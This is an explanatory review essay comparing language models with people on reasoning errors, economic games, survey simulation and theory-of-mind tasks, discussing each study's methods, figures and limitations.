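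The preprint *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022) reports the same rise and fall in errors on questions that contain a false assumption, such as which artist designed the Sagrada Família in Madrid. (The church is in Barcelona.) GPT-3-davinci-003 overlooked the false assumption 72% of the time, close to the human rate of 64%. ChatGPT-4 noticed it in 88% of the questions.

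A model can therefore become more accurate and less humanlike at the same time. A model with near-perfect accuracy makes too few mistakes to share many with people, but below that level accuracy and humanlikeness can rise together, as they did for PaLM 2.

Part of the improvement came from writing out the working. But when Hagendorff and colleagues told ChatGPT-4 to give only a short answer, it still got 88% of the arithmetic problems right. They suggest that the newer models had developed better intuitions, as people do after seeing similar problems. They could not check this because OpenAI had published little about the training. They did show that an older model, GPT-3-davinci-003, learned quickly from examples, going from 12% to 92% on doubling problems after reading seven solved ones.

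Whether this counts as losing humanlikeness depends on how researchers treat correct answers. *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* counts an answer as humanlike if it is correct and soundly reasoned, or if it shows a known human bias. It ranks GPT-4 as the most humanlike model tested, with 73.3% of answers qualifying. No model showed human biases in more than 21.7% of its answers, so correct answers must account for at least 51.6 percentage points of GPT-4's score. Under this definition, a model that never made a mistake would score 100% without sharing any human errors.

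Models still show some human biases. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* tested versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on a Wason-type task in English, Hebrew and Russian. The models were more accurate than people in every condition except ChatGPT in Russian. But when asked how common certain words are, they showed signs of the availability heuristic, the human habit of judging frequency by how easily examples come to mind.

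### Coffee, stew and the claim of shared mechanisms

Three studies from 2026 tested newer models and drew different conclusions about process. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) makes the boldest claim, that people and models share a mechanism. In one of its problems about everyday events, coffee is on a table, someone turns on the stove, and the reader must choose whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. The stove isn't heating the table, so the expected answer is "colder", and 79% of people chose it. When the problem used stew instead of coffee, fewer than 1% chose "colder".

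The main experiment used 433 such problems to test 142 people and 46 models. People averaged 71% correct. Gemma 4 12B, a small Google model that scored 61%, best predicted which problems people would miss. Across 22 groups of problems, its performance correlated with human accuracy at 0.89. The similarity also held, more weakly, for individual problems within a group and across the range of models, and it remained after the team allowed for how common the word sequences were. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 87% and 90% and resembled people less, the same pattern Hagendorff and colleagues had found.

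When a second group saw some problems twice, participants who had missed a problem the first time had about 3.8 times the odds of missing it again, so inattention alone does not explain people's mistakes. But a few of the "mistakes" may be sensible readings of the question. Someone who reads that stew is on the table and that Ali turns on the stove may well assume that Ali is about to heat the stew. When over 99% of people give the same answer, the most likely explanation is that they understood the story differently from the experimenters.

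To study the process, Studdiford and Lupyan examined the models' attention heads, which carry information from one word's position to another. They ran a model on a sentence such as "The painting is North of Ali" and replaced one head's output with its output for a slightly different sentence. If the answer changed when the new output came from a sentence about a mountain, they called the head content-sensitive. If it changed when the new output came from a sentence with "South" in place of "North", they called the head abstraction-sensitive. When they switched off content-sensitive heads, the models' answers stopped resembling people's much sooner than when they switched off abstraction-sensitive heads. Switching off abstraction-sensitive heads reduced the resemblance less than switching off heads at random.

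Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that both people and models reason about everyday events largely by matching patterns, in which the particular objects matter, rather than by applying abstract rules. The evidence for this is good in models, because the researchers changed something inside them and observed the effect. They infer the conclusion about people from the similarity in behaviour. One of their follow-up tests, which used stories that differed only in the object, such as coffee or stew, is less informative than it looks. Any difference in a model's answers to two such stories must depend on components that respond to the object, so removing those components would almost certainly make the model's answers less similar to people's, even if the model handled objects quite differently from people.

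### The same difficulties and the same choices

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) adapts clinical tests into a benchmark called NeuroCognition. In one test, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and must avoid boxes already known to be empty. In another, the player sorts cards by a rule that changes without warning. Each test has several versions, which are easy or hard and use text or images. The researchers ranked the versions by difficulty for ten models and eleven people, then compared the rankings.

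A typical pair of people agreed at 0.787, where 1 means identical rankings. Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with people was 0.79, and GPT-5's was 0.72. The other eight models were near zero or negative, so some of them did relatively well where people did badly. Haznitrama and colleagues suggest that the causes of the top two models' errors share some structure with human cognition.

A ranking of ten versions contains no information about particular mistakes, so it is weak support for that conclusion. The study's results on the box game also point to different causes for people's and models' mistakes. People said they went wrong mainly by forgetting which boxes they had opened, and their average score rose from 0.900 to 0.981 when the researchers displayed the full list of moves. Models always had the full list, so this kind of forgetting cannot explain their errors. They had trouble with images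 instead. In one comparison, GPT-5's score rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when text accompanied the picture, whereas people did about equally well in both conditions.

Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, used a theory from economics to test for more than a match in choices. Imagine a shopper deciding between ordinary jam and an expensive, better one. In the theory, the shopper values each jar as

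$$u = \alpha_Q q - \alpha_P p$$

where $q$ is quality, $p$ is price, and the two weights $\alpha_Q$ and $\alpha_P$ depend on the setting. A farm shop makes jam seem like a treat, which raises the weight on quality relative to price. A convenience store makes it seem like a staple and does the reverse.

The farm shop setting could also make the expensive jar more appealing by a fixed amount. More shoppers would buy it, as before, but their response to a price rise would stay the same. To distinguish these two effects, the team varied prices and quality descriptions as well as settings, in about 140,000 trials with 12 models.

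All 12 models chose the expensive product more often when the setting suggested a treat than when it suggested a routine purchase, on average more than twice as often. As the theory predicts, the settings had the most effect where a model had no strong preference to begin with. But the weight given to price and quality, which the researchers could measure in ten of the models, rarely changed in both of the ways predicted. Only 26% of the combinations of model and setting showed both less sensitivity to price and more to quality. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, 25% would have shown both by chance.

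Sun and colleagues do not infer a shared mechanism from the similar choices, because other theories could predict them too, but they do infer a different mechanism from the mismatch in weights. Geirhos and colleagues reasoned the same way about shared errors in image recognition. The inference to a different mechanism depends on the theory being right about people, though, and Sun and colleagues took the human predictions from earlier research without testing people on the same questions.

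Their results also limit what one can conclude from the bats in the cave. The settings had a larger average effect on GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash than on a smaller open model. Reasoning step by step increased the effect in two of four Qwen models and did not reliably reduce it in the other two. This may be because developers can reward a model for solving a puzzle correctly, but a choice between two jars of jam has no right answer.

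### Errors that people do not make

All these studies began with something psychologists already knew about people. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, argue that this method makes models look more human than they are. A test designed for people covers what people find hard, so it can reveal weaknesses that models share with us but will usually miss those that only models have.

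McCoy and colleagues start from the problem that shaped a system. They compare this with biology, where Clark's nutcracker, a bird that stores thousands of seeds and must find them again, has a better memory for places than a related jay that stores fewer. Because language models are trained mainly to predict the next word, they expected models to do better when the right answer was a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant.

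One such task is decoding a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Decoding means moving each letter back, whatever the message says. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely sequence of words. When reversing a list of words, it scored 97% for likely answers and 53% for unlikely ones. GPT-4 also did better on a more common version of a task. It could multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but made mistakes when multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31.

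When GPT-4 decoded a message incorrectly, its answer was often fluent. It decoded one message as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" when the correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning". People sometimes guess ahead when they decode, so a likely sentence would help them too. But someone shifting letters one at a time would be unlikely to end up with a grammatical sentence on a different subject.

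In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason step by step, and found that it still made such errors. It did much better overall, but its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It handled rare tasks nearly as well as common ones until the team made them harder. For example, when every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order.

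o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, but its hidden reasoning was far longer for the second letters. This difference in length is a process signature of the kind Sternberg found in reaction times. Such measures matter for current models, which probably score higher than o1 did in 2024, because accuracy near 100% leaves few errors to compare.

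McCoy and colleagues' argument weakens any general claim that models make the same errors as people. A high correlation between models and people on syllogisms covers only problems that psychologists chose because people fail them in interesting ways. Sun and colleagues similarly say that researchers in their field have looked much less for biases that only models have.

### From shared errors to shared process

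The argument that people and models share a process starts with the odd errors they have in common. Each question in the syllogism experiment had nine options. If one is correct and two systems pick at random among the other eight, they will choose the same wrong answer one time in eight, and will do so on ten questions in a row about once in a billion tries. Something other than coincidence must therefore explain why people and models keep agreeing on the same strange conclusions.

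It need not be a shared way of thinking. A teacher who finds the same ten strange mistakes in two exam papers suspects that one student copied from the other. The errors could have reached models in a similar way, through their training text. In terms of probability, if $E$ is the shared errors,

$$\frac{P(\text{same process} \mid E)}{P(\text{copied} \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid \text{same process})}{P(E \mid \text{copied})} \times \frac{P(\text{same process})}{P(\text{copied})}$$

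If both explanations predict the errors equally well, the first fraction on the right is 1, and the errors give no reason to prefer either explanation.

A model may learn a reasoning mistake from faulty arguments that people wrote in earnest, or from psychology books that describe the mistake. New problems rule out memorised answers, but a new story about doubling bats still follows a published pattern. The coffee and stew problems are a better test here, since no textbook describes the mistake they produce. That mistake probably reflects knowledge that people and models share, that people usually heat stew on a stove, but two quite different processes could use that knowledge.

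Lampinen and colleagues also raise the possibility that people and models arrived at the same bias separately because it is useful to both. In most everyday arguments, a conclusion that sounds true is true, so relying on belief saves effort and usually works. Expecting believable statements makes a model better at predicting text. On this account, people and models share a reason for the bias but may produce it by different steps.

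Copying human text cannot fully explain how models reason. Eisape and colleagues found that larger PaLM 2 models solved some syllogisms that most people get wrong, even though human text presumably contains the same mistakes. They suggest that the models may have learned better logic from computer code in their training data.

They also tried to describe the process with mReasoner, a program that implements a theory of human reasoning. It represents a few individuals who fit the premises, draws a conclusion from them, and sometimes searches for a counterexample. They compared the models with 923 versions of this program. Larger models behaved more like versions that often search for counterexamples, even when the comparison used only wrong answers. But this assumes that the models reason as the theory says people do, and other theories of human reasoning might have fitted just as well.

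The most direct way to separate the explanations is to change a model's training data, as Lampinen and colleagues propose. One could train two models on text describing the same world, but remove faulty arguments and discussions of reasoning errors from one model's text. If that model showed no content effects, the original models had probably copied them. If it still showed them, the better explanation would be a bias that arises from learning what is usually true. The experiment would be expensive, and finding every bad argument in so much text would be difficult.

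An easier test would be to teach a model an invented fact, for example that a made-up animal is poisonous, and then present invalid arguments for that conclusion. Nobody has ever made or described an error about this animal, so if the model accepted the arguments more often after learning the fact, belief would be influencing its logic, and it would not be repeating an old mistake. The model might still have learned this general habit from human text, so this test works best alongside the first.

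Neither experiment would show that models follow the same steps as people. To test that, researchers need to intervene on people and models in comparable ways and see whether their errors change alike. Hagendorff and colleagues did the model half of such a comparison by telling GPT-3-davinci-003 to use algebra. Tempting wrong answers fell from 80% to 29%, but correct answers rose only from 5% to 28%, and other mistakes rose from 15% to 43%. If people given the same instruction mostly moved from the tempting answer to the right one, that would count against a shared process, however similar their original mistakes had been.

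## Playing economic games like one person or like a population

Unlike a logic puzzle, the question of how much money to give a stranger has no logically correct answer. Economists study such choices with short games, which language models can play from the same instructions. *A Turing Test* (Mei, Xie and colleagues, 2023) found GPT-4's behaviour and personality scores "statistically indistinguishable from a random human". *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024) found that nearly every method tried failed to make models answer as a group of people does. The first study compared one choice at a time, while the second compared the spread of a thousand choices.

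### Which of two moves is more common

Mei and colleagues had records from 88,595 people, mostly students, who had played six games on a teaching platform. Another 19,719 people had taken a personality test, for a total of 108,314. In the dictator game, a player decides how much of a sum to give to somebody else. The ultimatum game is the same, except that the second player can reject the offer, in which case neither gets anything. In the trust game, an investor sends money to a banker, the amount is tripled, and the banker decides how much to return. In the other three games, players decide how much to contribute to a shared pot, how many boxes to open when one of them hides a bomb, and whether to cooperate with a partner or exploit them (the prisoner's dilemma).

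The games had eight roles in total, counting both roles in games that have two. GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 played each role 30 times, in separate sessions. The team could not pay the models, so it asked them how they would play.

To compare the model with people, the team randomly drew one of the model's moves and one person's move. The move that was more common among people counted as more human. If both were equally common, usually because they were the same move, the result was a tie.

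| Player compared with a random person | More typical | Tied | Less typical |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 45.2% | 23.5% | 31.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 30.0% | 24.7% | 45.3% |
| Another random person | 39.5% | 21.1% | 39.5% |

GPT-4 therefore did better than a real person would. This is possible because the test rewards typical moves, and real people often make unusual ones.

Suppose people choose A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and a model always chooses A. The model ties with everyone who chose A and beats everyone who chose B, so it wins 40% of comparisons and never loses. A real person would win only 24% (0.6 × 0.4) and lose just as many. But a judge who knows that the model always chooses A can identify it whenever the two moves differ, which happens in 40% of comparisons, and has to guess in the rest.

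Mei and colleagues point out this limitation in a footnote. They chose a judge who knows only about people because they thought this was closer to Turing's original proposal. That is reasonable for a first meeting with a chatbot, but someone who uses one every day will learn its habits.

In two of the roles, GPT-4 behaved much like the model in the example. It gave away exactly half in every session, both as dictator and as the player making the offer in the ultimatum game. A sizeable share of human dictators gave nothing, which neither model ever did.

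A model can also fail the test by making a move that is common among people. GPT-4 opened the prisoner's dilemma by cooperating in 91.7% of sessions, compared with 45.1% of people. Because slightly more than half of people defected, cooperation counted as the less typical move, and GPT-4 won 3.8% of comparisons and lost 50.3%.

Mei and colleagues do not treat GPT-4's narrow spread as evidence against their conclusion. Most of the people played each game once, so the variation in the human data is between people. The model's 30 sessions all came from one system, so its variation is more like that of one person who plays 30 times. This is a good reason not to expect one model to vary like a population. But it doesn't show that the model varies as a person would, because nobody in the comparison played the same game 30 times.

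The team also estimated what each player appeared to be maximising, using the formula

$$U = b \times \text{own payoff} + (1-b) \times \text{partner's payoff}$$

A purely selfish player has $b = 1$, and a player who cares equally about both players' payoffs has $b = 0.5$. Across all the games, 0.5 fitted the models best and 0.6 fitted people best. But the best fit for the ultimatum game alone was 1. An even split costs a dictator half the money, whereas in the ultimatum game it may be the most profitable offer, because people often reject low ones. GPT-4 made the same offer in both games, so we can't tell from the offer alone whether it was being generous.

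### A game about guessing what others will do

Gao and colleagues used a game from *The 11–20 Money Request Game* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012). Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20, and each receives what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other also gets a 20-shekel bonus.

The obvious request is 20. A player who expects the other to ask for 20 should ask for 19, and a player who expects 19 should ask for 18. Economists call this level-k reasoning, where $k$ is the number of steps a player takes from the obvious starting point. Arad and Rubinstein had 108 economics students in Tel Aviv play the game.

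| Request | Steps of reasoning | Equilibrium | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 5% | 6% |
| 19 | 1 | 10% | 12% |
| 18 | 2 | 15% | 30% |
| 17 | 3 | 20% | 32% |
| 16 | 4 | 25% | 6% |
| 15 | 5 | 25% | 1% |
| 11 to 14 | 6 to 9 | 0% | 13% |

In the equilibrium, no player can gain by changing their request. If everyone else follows those percentages, any request from 15 to 20 earns 20 shekels on average. Asking for 18, for example, earns 18 plus a 10% chance of the bonus, which adds 2 on average. The students mostly stopped after two or three steps instead of playing this way.

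The students' written explanations provide some evidence about process. Almost all the students who asked for 17, 18 or 19 described reasoning in steps. Those who asked for lower numbers often said they had guessed, and only one explained a request of 16 as four steps of reasoning. So a low number in this game usually doesn't mean the player thought further ahead.

Gao and colleagues ran eight models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families through the game, with 1,000 separate sessions each. The advanced models mostly asked for 19 or 20, while the most common human request was 17. GPT-3.5 was an exception. It made requests at every level and varied more than people did. The Jensen-Shannon divergence from the human answers was statistically significant for all eight models.

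The team then tried to make the models more humanlike. Telling them to reason step by step mostly didn't help, and neither did giving them the ages, incomes and other details of real participants. When the prompt included examples of answers, the models largely copied them. Giving GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 access to the original paper brought their answers closer to people's, but a significant difference remained. Centaur, a model trained to predict people's choices, gave varied answers, but they still didn't match people's.

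In the one attempt that succeeded, the team trained GPT-4o further on a reconstruction of the 108 students' choices and reasons, after which a statistical test could no longer distinguish the model's answers from the students'. But the test compared the model with the data it was trained on, so the model may have memorised the percentages.

Memorisation could also explain why models had looked more human in other games. In the beauty contest, players choose a number and try to come closest to a fraction, often two-thirds, of the group's average. This game tests the same kind of reasoning as the 11–20 game but is much better known. When Gao and colleagues asked the models for each game's instructions, they reproduced those of the beauty contest correctly 75% to 100% of the time and almost never those of the 11–20 game. This doesn't show that the models had memorised how people play the beauty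 contest.

Some of the failures were misunderstandings. Two Claude models sometimes explained their choice as if the bonus went to the player who asked for one shekel more. GPT-4 gave a more sensible explanation, saying it asked for 19 because it disliked losses. The team also ran a version in which every request below 20 costs the same three shekels, so a dislike of losses gives no reason to prefer 19 to 17. GPT-4's answers did not change, which counts against its explanation. People's choices didn't change significantly in that version either, so the result doesn't count against GPT-4's resemblance to them.

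Larger models may now depart from the human pattern in the other direction. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that models reason more deeply as they get bigger, and that beyond some size their play moves towards the equilibrium and away from human play. In a repeated game, each model kept to one depth of reasoning throughout.

### Separating the criterion from the game

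The two teams' different criteria do not fully explain their disagreement. A model that always asked for 17 shekels would pass the first team's test, winning 68% of comparisons and tying the other 32%, because 17 is the most common human request. It would fail the second team's test because people's requests vary.

The actual models would have failed both tests in this game. A model that always asked for 19 would win 26% of comparisons, tie 12% and lose 62%, whereas a random person would win about 38% and lose about 38%. The model's favourite move was also popular with people in several of the first team's games, but not in the 11–20 game. The two papers alone therefore cannot show how much of their disagreement comes from the criterion and how much from the choice of games.

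*How Different AI Chatbots Behave?* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up that shares several authors with the first study, comes closer to separating the two criteria. It applies both to models from five companies, using the same six games and human data, with 50 answers per game. Llama 3.1 405B did best on the test of typical moves, winning 46.4% of comparisons. But no model's answers came close to the human distribution, as measured by Wasserstein distance.

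The rankings also differed. The model with the most humanlike distribution was a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had lost more comparisons than it won in the original study. Xie and colleagues think its advantage came from its relatively varied choices. Within the Llama 3 and Claude 3 families, the smaller models also made more varied choices than the larger ones. Even in the same games, a model can be good at producing typical moves but bad at reproducing the population's distribution of moves.

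### Making a crowd out of different agents

A researcher can get a varied crowd from one model by giving its copies different instructions. Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, did this with GPT-4o, using instructions that each described a certain depth of strategic reasoning. They then searched for the mixture of instructions whose combined answers best matched the original 11–20 results, and found one that matched them closely.

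On its own, this match would be as unimpressive as that of the retrained GPT-4o, because with enough instructions to choose from, some mixture will fit almost any data. Manning and Horton give the example of an instruction to offer between 6 and 9 dollars, which could perfectly match what people give away out of 20 but makes no sense if they have only 5. They therefore tested their agents on games they had not used to choose the mixture. In four new versions of the game, the mixture's prediction error was 53% to 73% lower than that of GPT-4o without special instructions. Mixtures of historical figures or Myers-Briggs personality types sometimes fitted one version well but did not generalize to others.

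For a larger test, they generated 883,320 games by varying features such as the range of numbers and the size of the bonus. They drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play one each. On average, the agents gave the moves people made 1.54 times as much probability as GPT-4o did without instructions, 1.38 times as much as the equilibrium did, and 1.48 times as much as an established model of level-k reasoning did.

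This is good evidence against the strongest reading of Gao and colleagues' results, that language models cannot reproduce a human distribution in new settings. But the researchers found the right mixture of reasoning depths by fitting the agents to human data, rather than getting it from GPT-4o. The result also does not show that any one agent behaves like a particular person. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026), which tests simulated players on 884 unseen variants of the game, notes that almost every participant makes just one request, which is too little to build a profile of that person.

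### Instant noodles and the limits of averages

The same issue arises when researchers use models to simulate surveys. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an unpublished Korean survey from 2010, which the models are unlikely to have seen in training. The survey asked shoppers about 12 promotions for instant noodles, such as a coupon or a free gift for one of three brands. For each promotion, shoppers said whether they would buy any noodles, which brand and how many packs.

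Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted fairly well which promotions would sell more packs. Its average quantities correlated with people's at 0.768 across the 12 promotions. The spread of its answers was much less accurate, with a Wasserstein distance of 1.467, or about one and a half packs per answer. A baseline that predicted the same pooled human distribution for every promotion did better, with a distance of 0.641.

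Moon and colleagues calculated the baseline from the human answers that the models had to predict, which gave it an advantage and means it could not replace a survey. It still gives a sense of scale, and none of the ten models beat it on quantity.

The models did much better on choice of brand. The best one, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, had a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.014 from people's choices, against 0.074 for the baseline. Moon and colleagues suggest this is because the prompt linked each promotion to a brand and the training text contains plenty of similar shopping behaviour. Models can match a human distribution in some cases, so a researcher has to check each question separately.

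Four models always chose to buy. Their error was small, at 4.8 percentage points, only because about 95% of people also chose to buy.

These results are compatible with more optimistic findings about predicting experiments. According to Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, a study in *Nature* led by the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar found that models such as GPT-4 predict the outcomes of many social science experiments surprisingly well. An outcome is often a difference between two group averages, which a model can predict correctly even when its simulated participants are far too similar to one another.

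### Predicting a person and reproducing a population

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that several researchers from the first economic games study helped build, tested 20 models on tasks such as predicting a player's next move, a person's answer to a personality question, or a person's age from their personality scores. It measured how often or how closely a model's predictions matched each individual, and how far the whole set of predictions was from the whole set of human answers.

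| Model | Rank for individuals | Rank for populations | Spread of answers (people = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 3 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 9 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 | 11 | 0.63 |
| Centaur | 18 | 2 | 0.93 |

The last column compares standard deviations. Those of the general-purpose models were between just over half and about two-thirds of the human figure, so the narrow variation that the 2023 study found in GPT-4 persisted in models released in 2026. Centaur varied nearly as much as people did but predicted each person's choices poorly.

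Predicting individuals' answers and reproducing the group's distribution of answers conflict to some extent. Suppose 70% of the people with a certain profile answer "yes". A model that always predicts "yes" for them is right 70% of the time, but it predicts that no one answers "no". A model that says "yes" at random 70% of the time reproduces the group's split, but it is right about individuals only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

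Despite the conflict, a model can improve at matching both populations and individuals. Huang and colleagues further trained two models on about 649,000 examples of human behaviour, and the models' scores improved by 46% to 63% for populations and by 4% to 12% for individuals. The examples came from the same kinds of sources as the test, so the gains could be smaller on unfamiliar tasks.

### What post-training does to diversity

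One likely cause of the narrow spread is post-training. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, examined this with 45 models and 20 sets of human data, from opinion polls to moral dilemmas. The models had to predict what share of a group would choose each option. The score is roughly

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{distance from the model's prediction to people}}{\text{distance from an even split to people}}\right)$$

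where the distance is the share of answers that would have to change to make the two distributions equal. If people split 70 to 30, an even split is 20 points away. A prediction of 60 to 40 is 10 points away and scores 50. A prediction that everyone will choose the popular option is 30 points away and scores −50, even though it names the right majority. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero.

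The team compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions. Post-training improved scores by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as people disagreed more (correlation −0.942), and post-training lowered scores once disagreement passed about 0.8 on a scale from 0 (everyone agrees) to 1 (an even split). For a question with two options, 0.8 is a split of about 76 to 24.

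Hu, Baumann and colleagues explain the pattern by what each stage of training rewards. In the first stage, a model does badly if it gives a low probability to something people often write, so it has to give some probability to every common answer. In post-training, it can earn a high reward by always giving the best reply. They estimated that post-training added 6.46 points directly, probably by making models better at following instructions, and took away 1.74 by making their predictions less varied.

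The comparison is not entirely clean, because the team measured the two kinds of model differently. It took the base models' predictions from the probabilities they gave each option, but asked the post-trained models to state percentages because these were considerably more accurate than those models' own probabilities. A post-trained model can therefore describe how people's answers vary and still give nearly the same answer itself every time, so a high score on this benchmark does not show that a model behaves like a population.

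Having models reason before answering doesn't seem to help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored slightly lower when it did so, and in the noodle survey it made the models' distributions of answers less like the human one.

### Why other predictors also narrow the spread

Systems other than language models also produce too little variation. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, gave three models a Taiwanese voter's answers to 28 survey questions and asked them to predict the same person's answers to 14 others. For comparison, they trained a random forest, a standard statistical method that combines many decision trees, on about 960 voters from the same survey.

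The random forest's predictions had 0.72 times the human standard deviation. The ratios for the three language models were 0.67, 0.84 and 0.85, so two of them varied more than the random forest. A simpler statistical model that used only demographic details had a ratio of 0.38. The random forest was still the most accurate, with 58.3% of answers exactly right, compared with 52.1% for the best language model.

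Some narrowing is unavoidable when a system gives its best guess about each person. If $X$ is what the system knows about people and $Y$ is their answers, the variation in the answers has two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}\big(E[Y \mid X]\big) + E\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid X)\big]$$

The variation in people's answers combines the variation in the best possible guesses with the variation among people about whom the system has the same information. The guesses include only the first part. If the system's information accounts for a quarter of the variance, even the best possible guesses will have only half the standard deviation of the real answers.

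This weakens any argument that a narrow spread shows something peculiar to language models, and it probably explains part of the narrowness in BehaviorBench, where many tasks ask for a prediction about one person. It doesn't explain the results in the 11–20 game, because Gao and colleagues asked the models to play, not to predict a particular student's choice. The models' answers were also centred on the wrong numbers as well as too similar.

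Ku and colleagues also tested whether safety training was responsible by disabling the part of each model that makes it refuse requests. The spread rose from 0.85 to 0.90 in one model but fell from 0.84 to 0.76 in another and from 0.67 to 0.45 in the third, so safety training has no uniform effect on diversity. But this procedure leaves the rest of post-training in place, so the result doesn't contradict the comparison between base models and assistants.

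### Variation that belongs to somebody

Raising a model's temperature is an easy way to widen the spread of its answers, but it can make a simulation worse. Bang, Kim and Min (2026) show why in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*. They gave models from three families the age, race, education, party and other details of real Americans and asked for those people's political opinions.

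The simulated people were too predictable. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in their answers as in real people's, and members of the same party were too alike. GPT-6.1 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, was the most extreme, with less than half the human spread within each party.

Raising the temperature, telling the model to avoid stereotypes and adding life stories all made opinions less uniform. On a Qwen model, however, they did so mainly by making each simulated person less consistent. Bang and colleagues measured this with test-retest reliability, the share of all variation that consists of stable differences between people:

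$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{variation between people}}{\text{variation between people} + \text{variation within each person}}$$

Even with the usual remedies, the Qwen simulations were only 33% to 59% as reliable as real people. When an earlier study surveyed real people twice, ten days apart, 8.1% of answers moved from one side of an issue to the other. Among the simulated people, 15% to 18% of answers did. A pollster using the simulations to track opinion would see people changing their minds about twice as often as they really do.

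Bang and colleagues instead gave each simulated person lasting traits, such as how closely they follow politics and where they disagree with their party. With these traits and an adjustment that made answers more consistent, 7.4% of the Qwen model's answers switched sides. The method also weakened the links between opinions on unrelated issues, though it still matched people less well than a second human sample did.

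By these figures, people mostly repeat themselves when asked the same question twice, at least about politics. The narrow range of GPT-4's moves could therefore be humanlike in one sense, since a model that always splits the money evenly could be a reasonable imitation of one fair-minded person. Running it a thousand times would imitate that same person each time, not a thousand different people.

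## Whether models that pass false-belief tests reason as people do

Studies of economic games compare a model's choices with people's but rarely trace how the model arrived at them. Two teams have gone further with a short test from child psychology, tracing the steps inside models as they answer it.

Psychologists use *false-belief tasks* to test *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what others believe, want and feel. In one version, Sally leaves her sandwich on the table and goes out. While she is away, Anne hides it under the couch. When Sally comes back, she will look on the table, because she didn't see Anne move the sandwich. In another version, Sam finds a bag of popcorn marked "chocolate". She can't see inside, so when she reads the label she will think the bag contains chocolate. Children begin to pass false-belief tasks at about four, according to Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser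 (2025) in *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models*.

### The early successes

Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, tested a series of models on 40 false-belief tasks. The first version of GPT-3 solved about 40% of them, similar to children of three and a half, and the second version solved 70%, similar to six-year-olds. GPT-3-davinci-003 solved 93%, the level of nine-year-olds, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026).

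In all of these stories, however, the character was mistaken, so a model that always chose the old location or the wrong label would have scored 100%. Kosinski's later paper, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), prevented this by building each task from eight stories. One contained a false belief, three were close variants in which the character knew the truth, and the other four were reversed versions of the first four. To solve a task, a model had to get all eight right. Davinci-003 now solved 20% of the tasks, while GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-olds do. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote the stories from scratch so that models could not have memorised them.

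The stricter scoring accounts for part of davinci-003's drop. A model with an independent 93% chance of getting each story right would get all eight right 56% of the time (0.93⁸). Davinci-003 scored only 20%, so it probably did worse on the added stories. By the same arithmetic, GPT-4's 75% corresponds to about 96% per story.

In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) compared language models with adults on false-belief stories, some published and some newly written. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and the adults were all close to perfect on both kinds. Five of the 51 adults made one mistake each, typically by answering too vaguely ("He'll look in the room"). The models therefore matched people in accuracy, but there were too few mistakes to test whether they make the same errors.

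### Small changes to the stories

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, altered two of Kosinski's stories in ways that should have changed the answer. The paper reports the probability that GPT-3.5 gave to its top answer about what the character thinks.

| Story | Expected answer | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sam reads the label "chocolate" on an opaque bag of popcorn | Chocolate | Chocolate, 99% |
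| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | Chocolate, 95% |
| The bag is opaque and Sam can't read | Neither | Chocolate, 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her it is popcorn | Popcorn | Chocolate, 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | Chocolate, 87% |
| John puts a cat in a basket, and Mark moves it to a box while John is out | Basket | Basket, 98% |
| The containers are a glass chest and a clear plastic box | Box | Chest, 94% |
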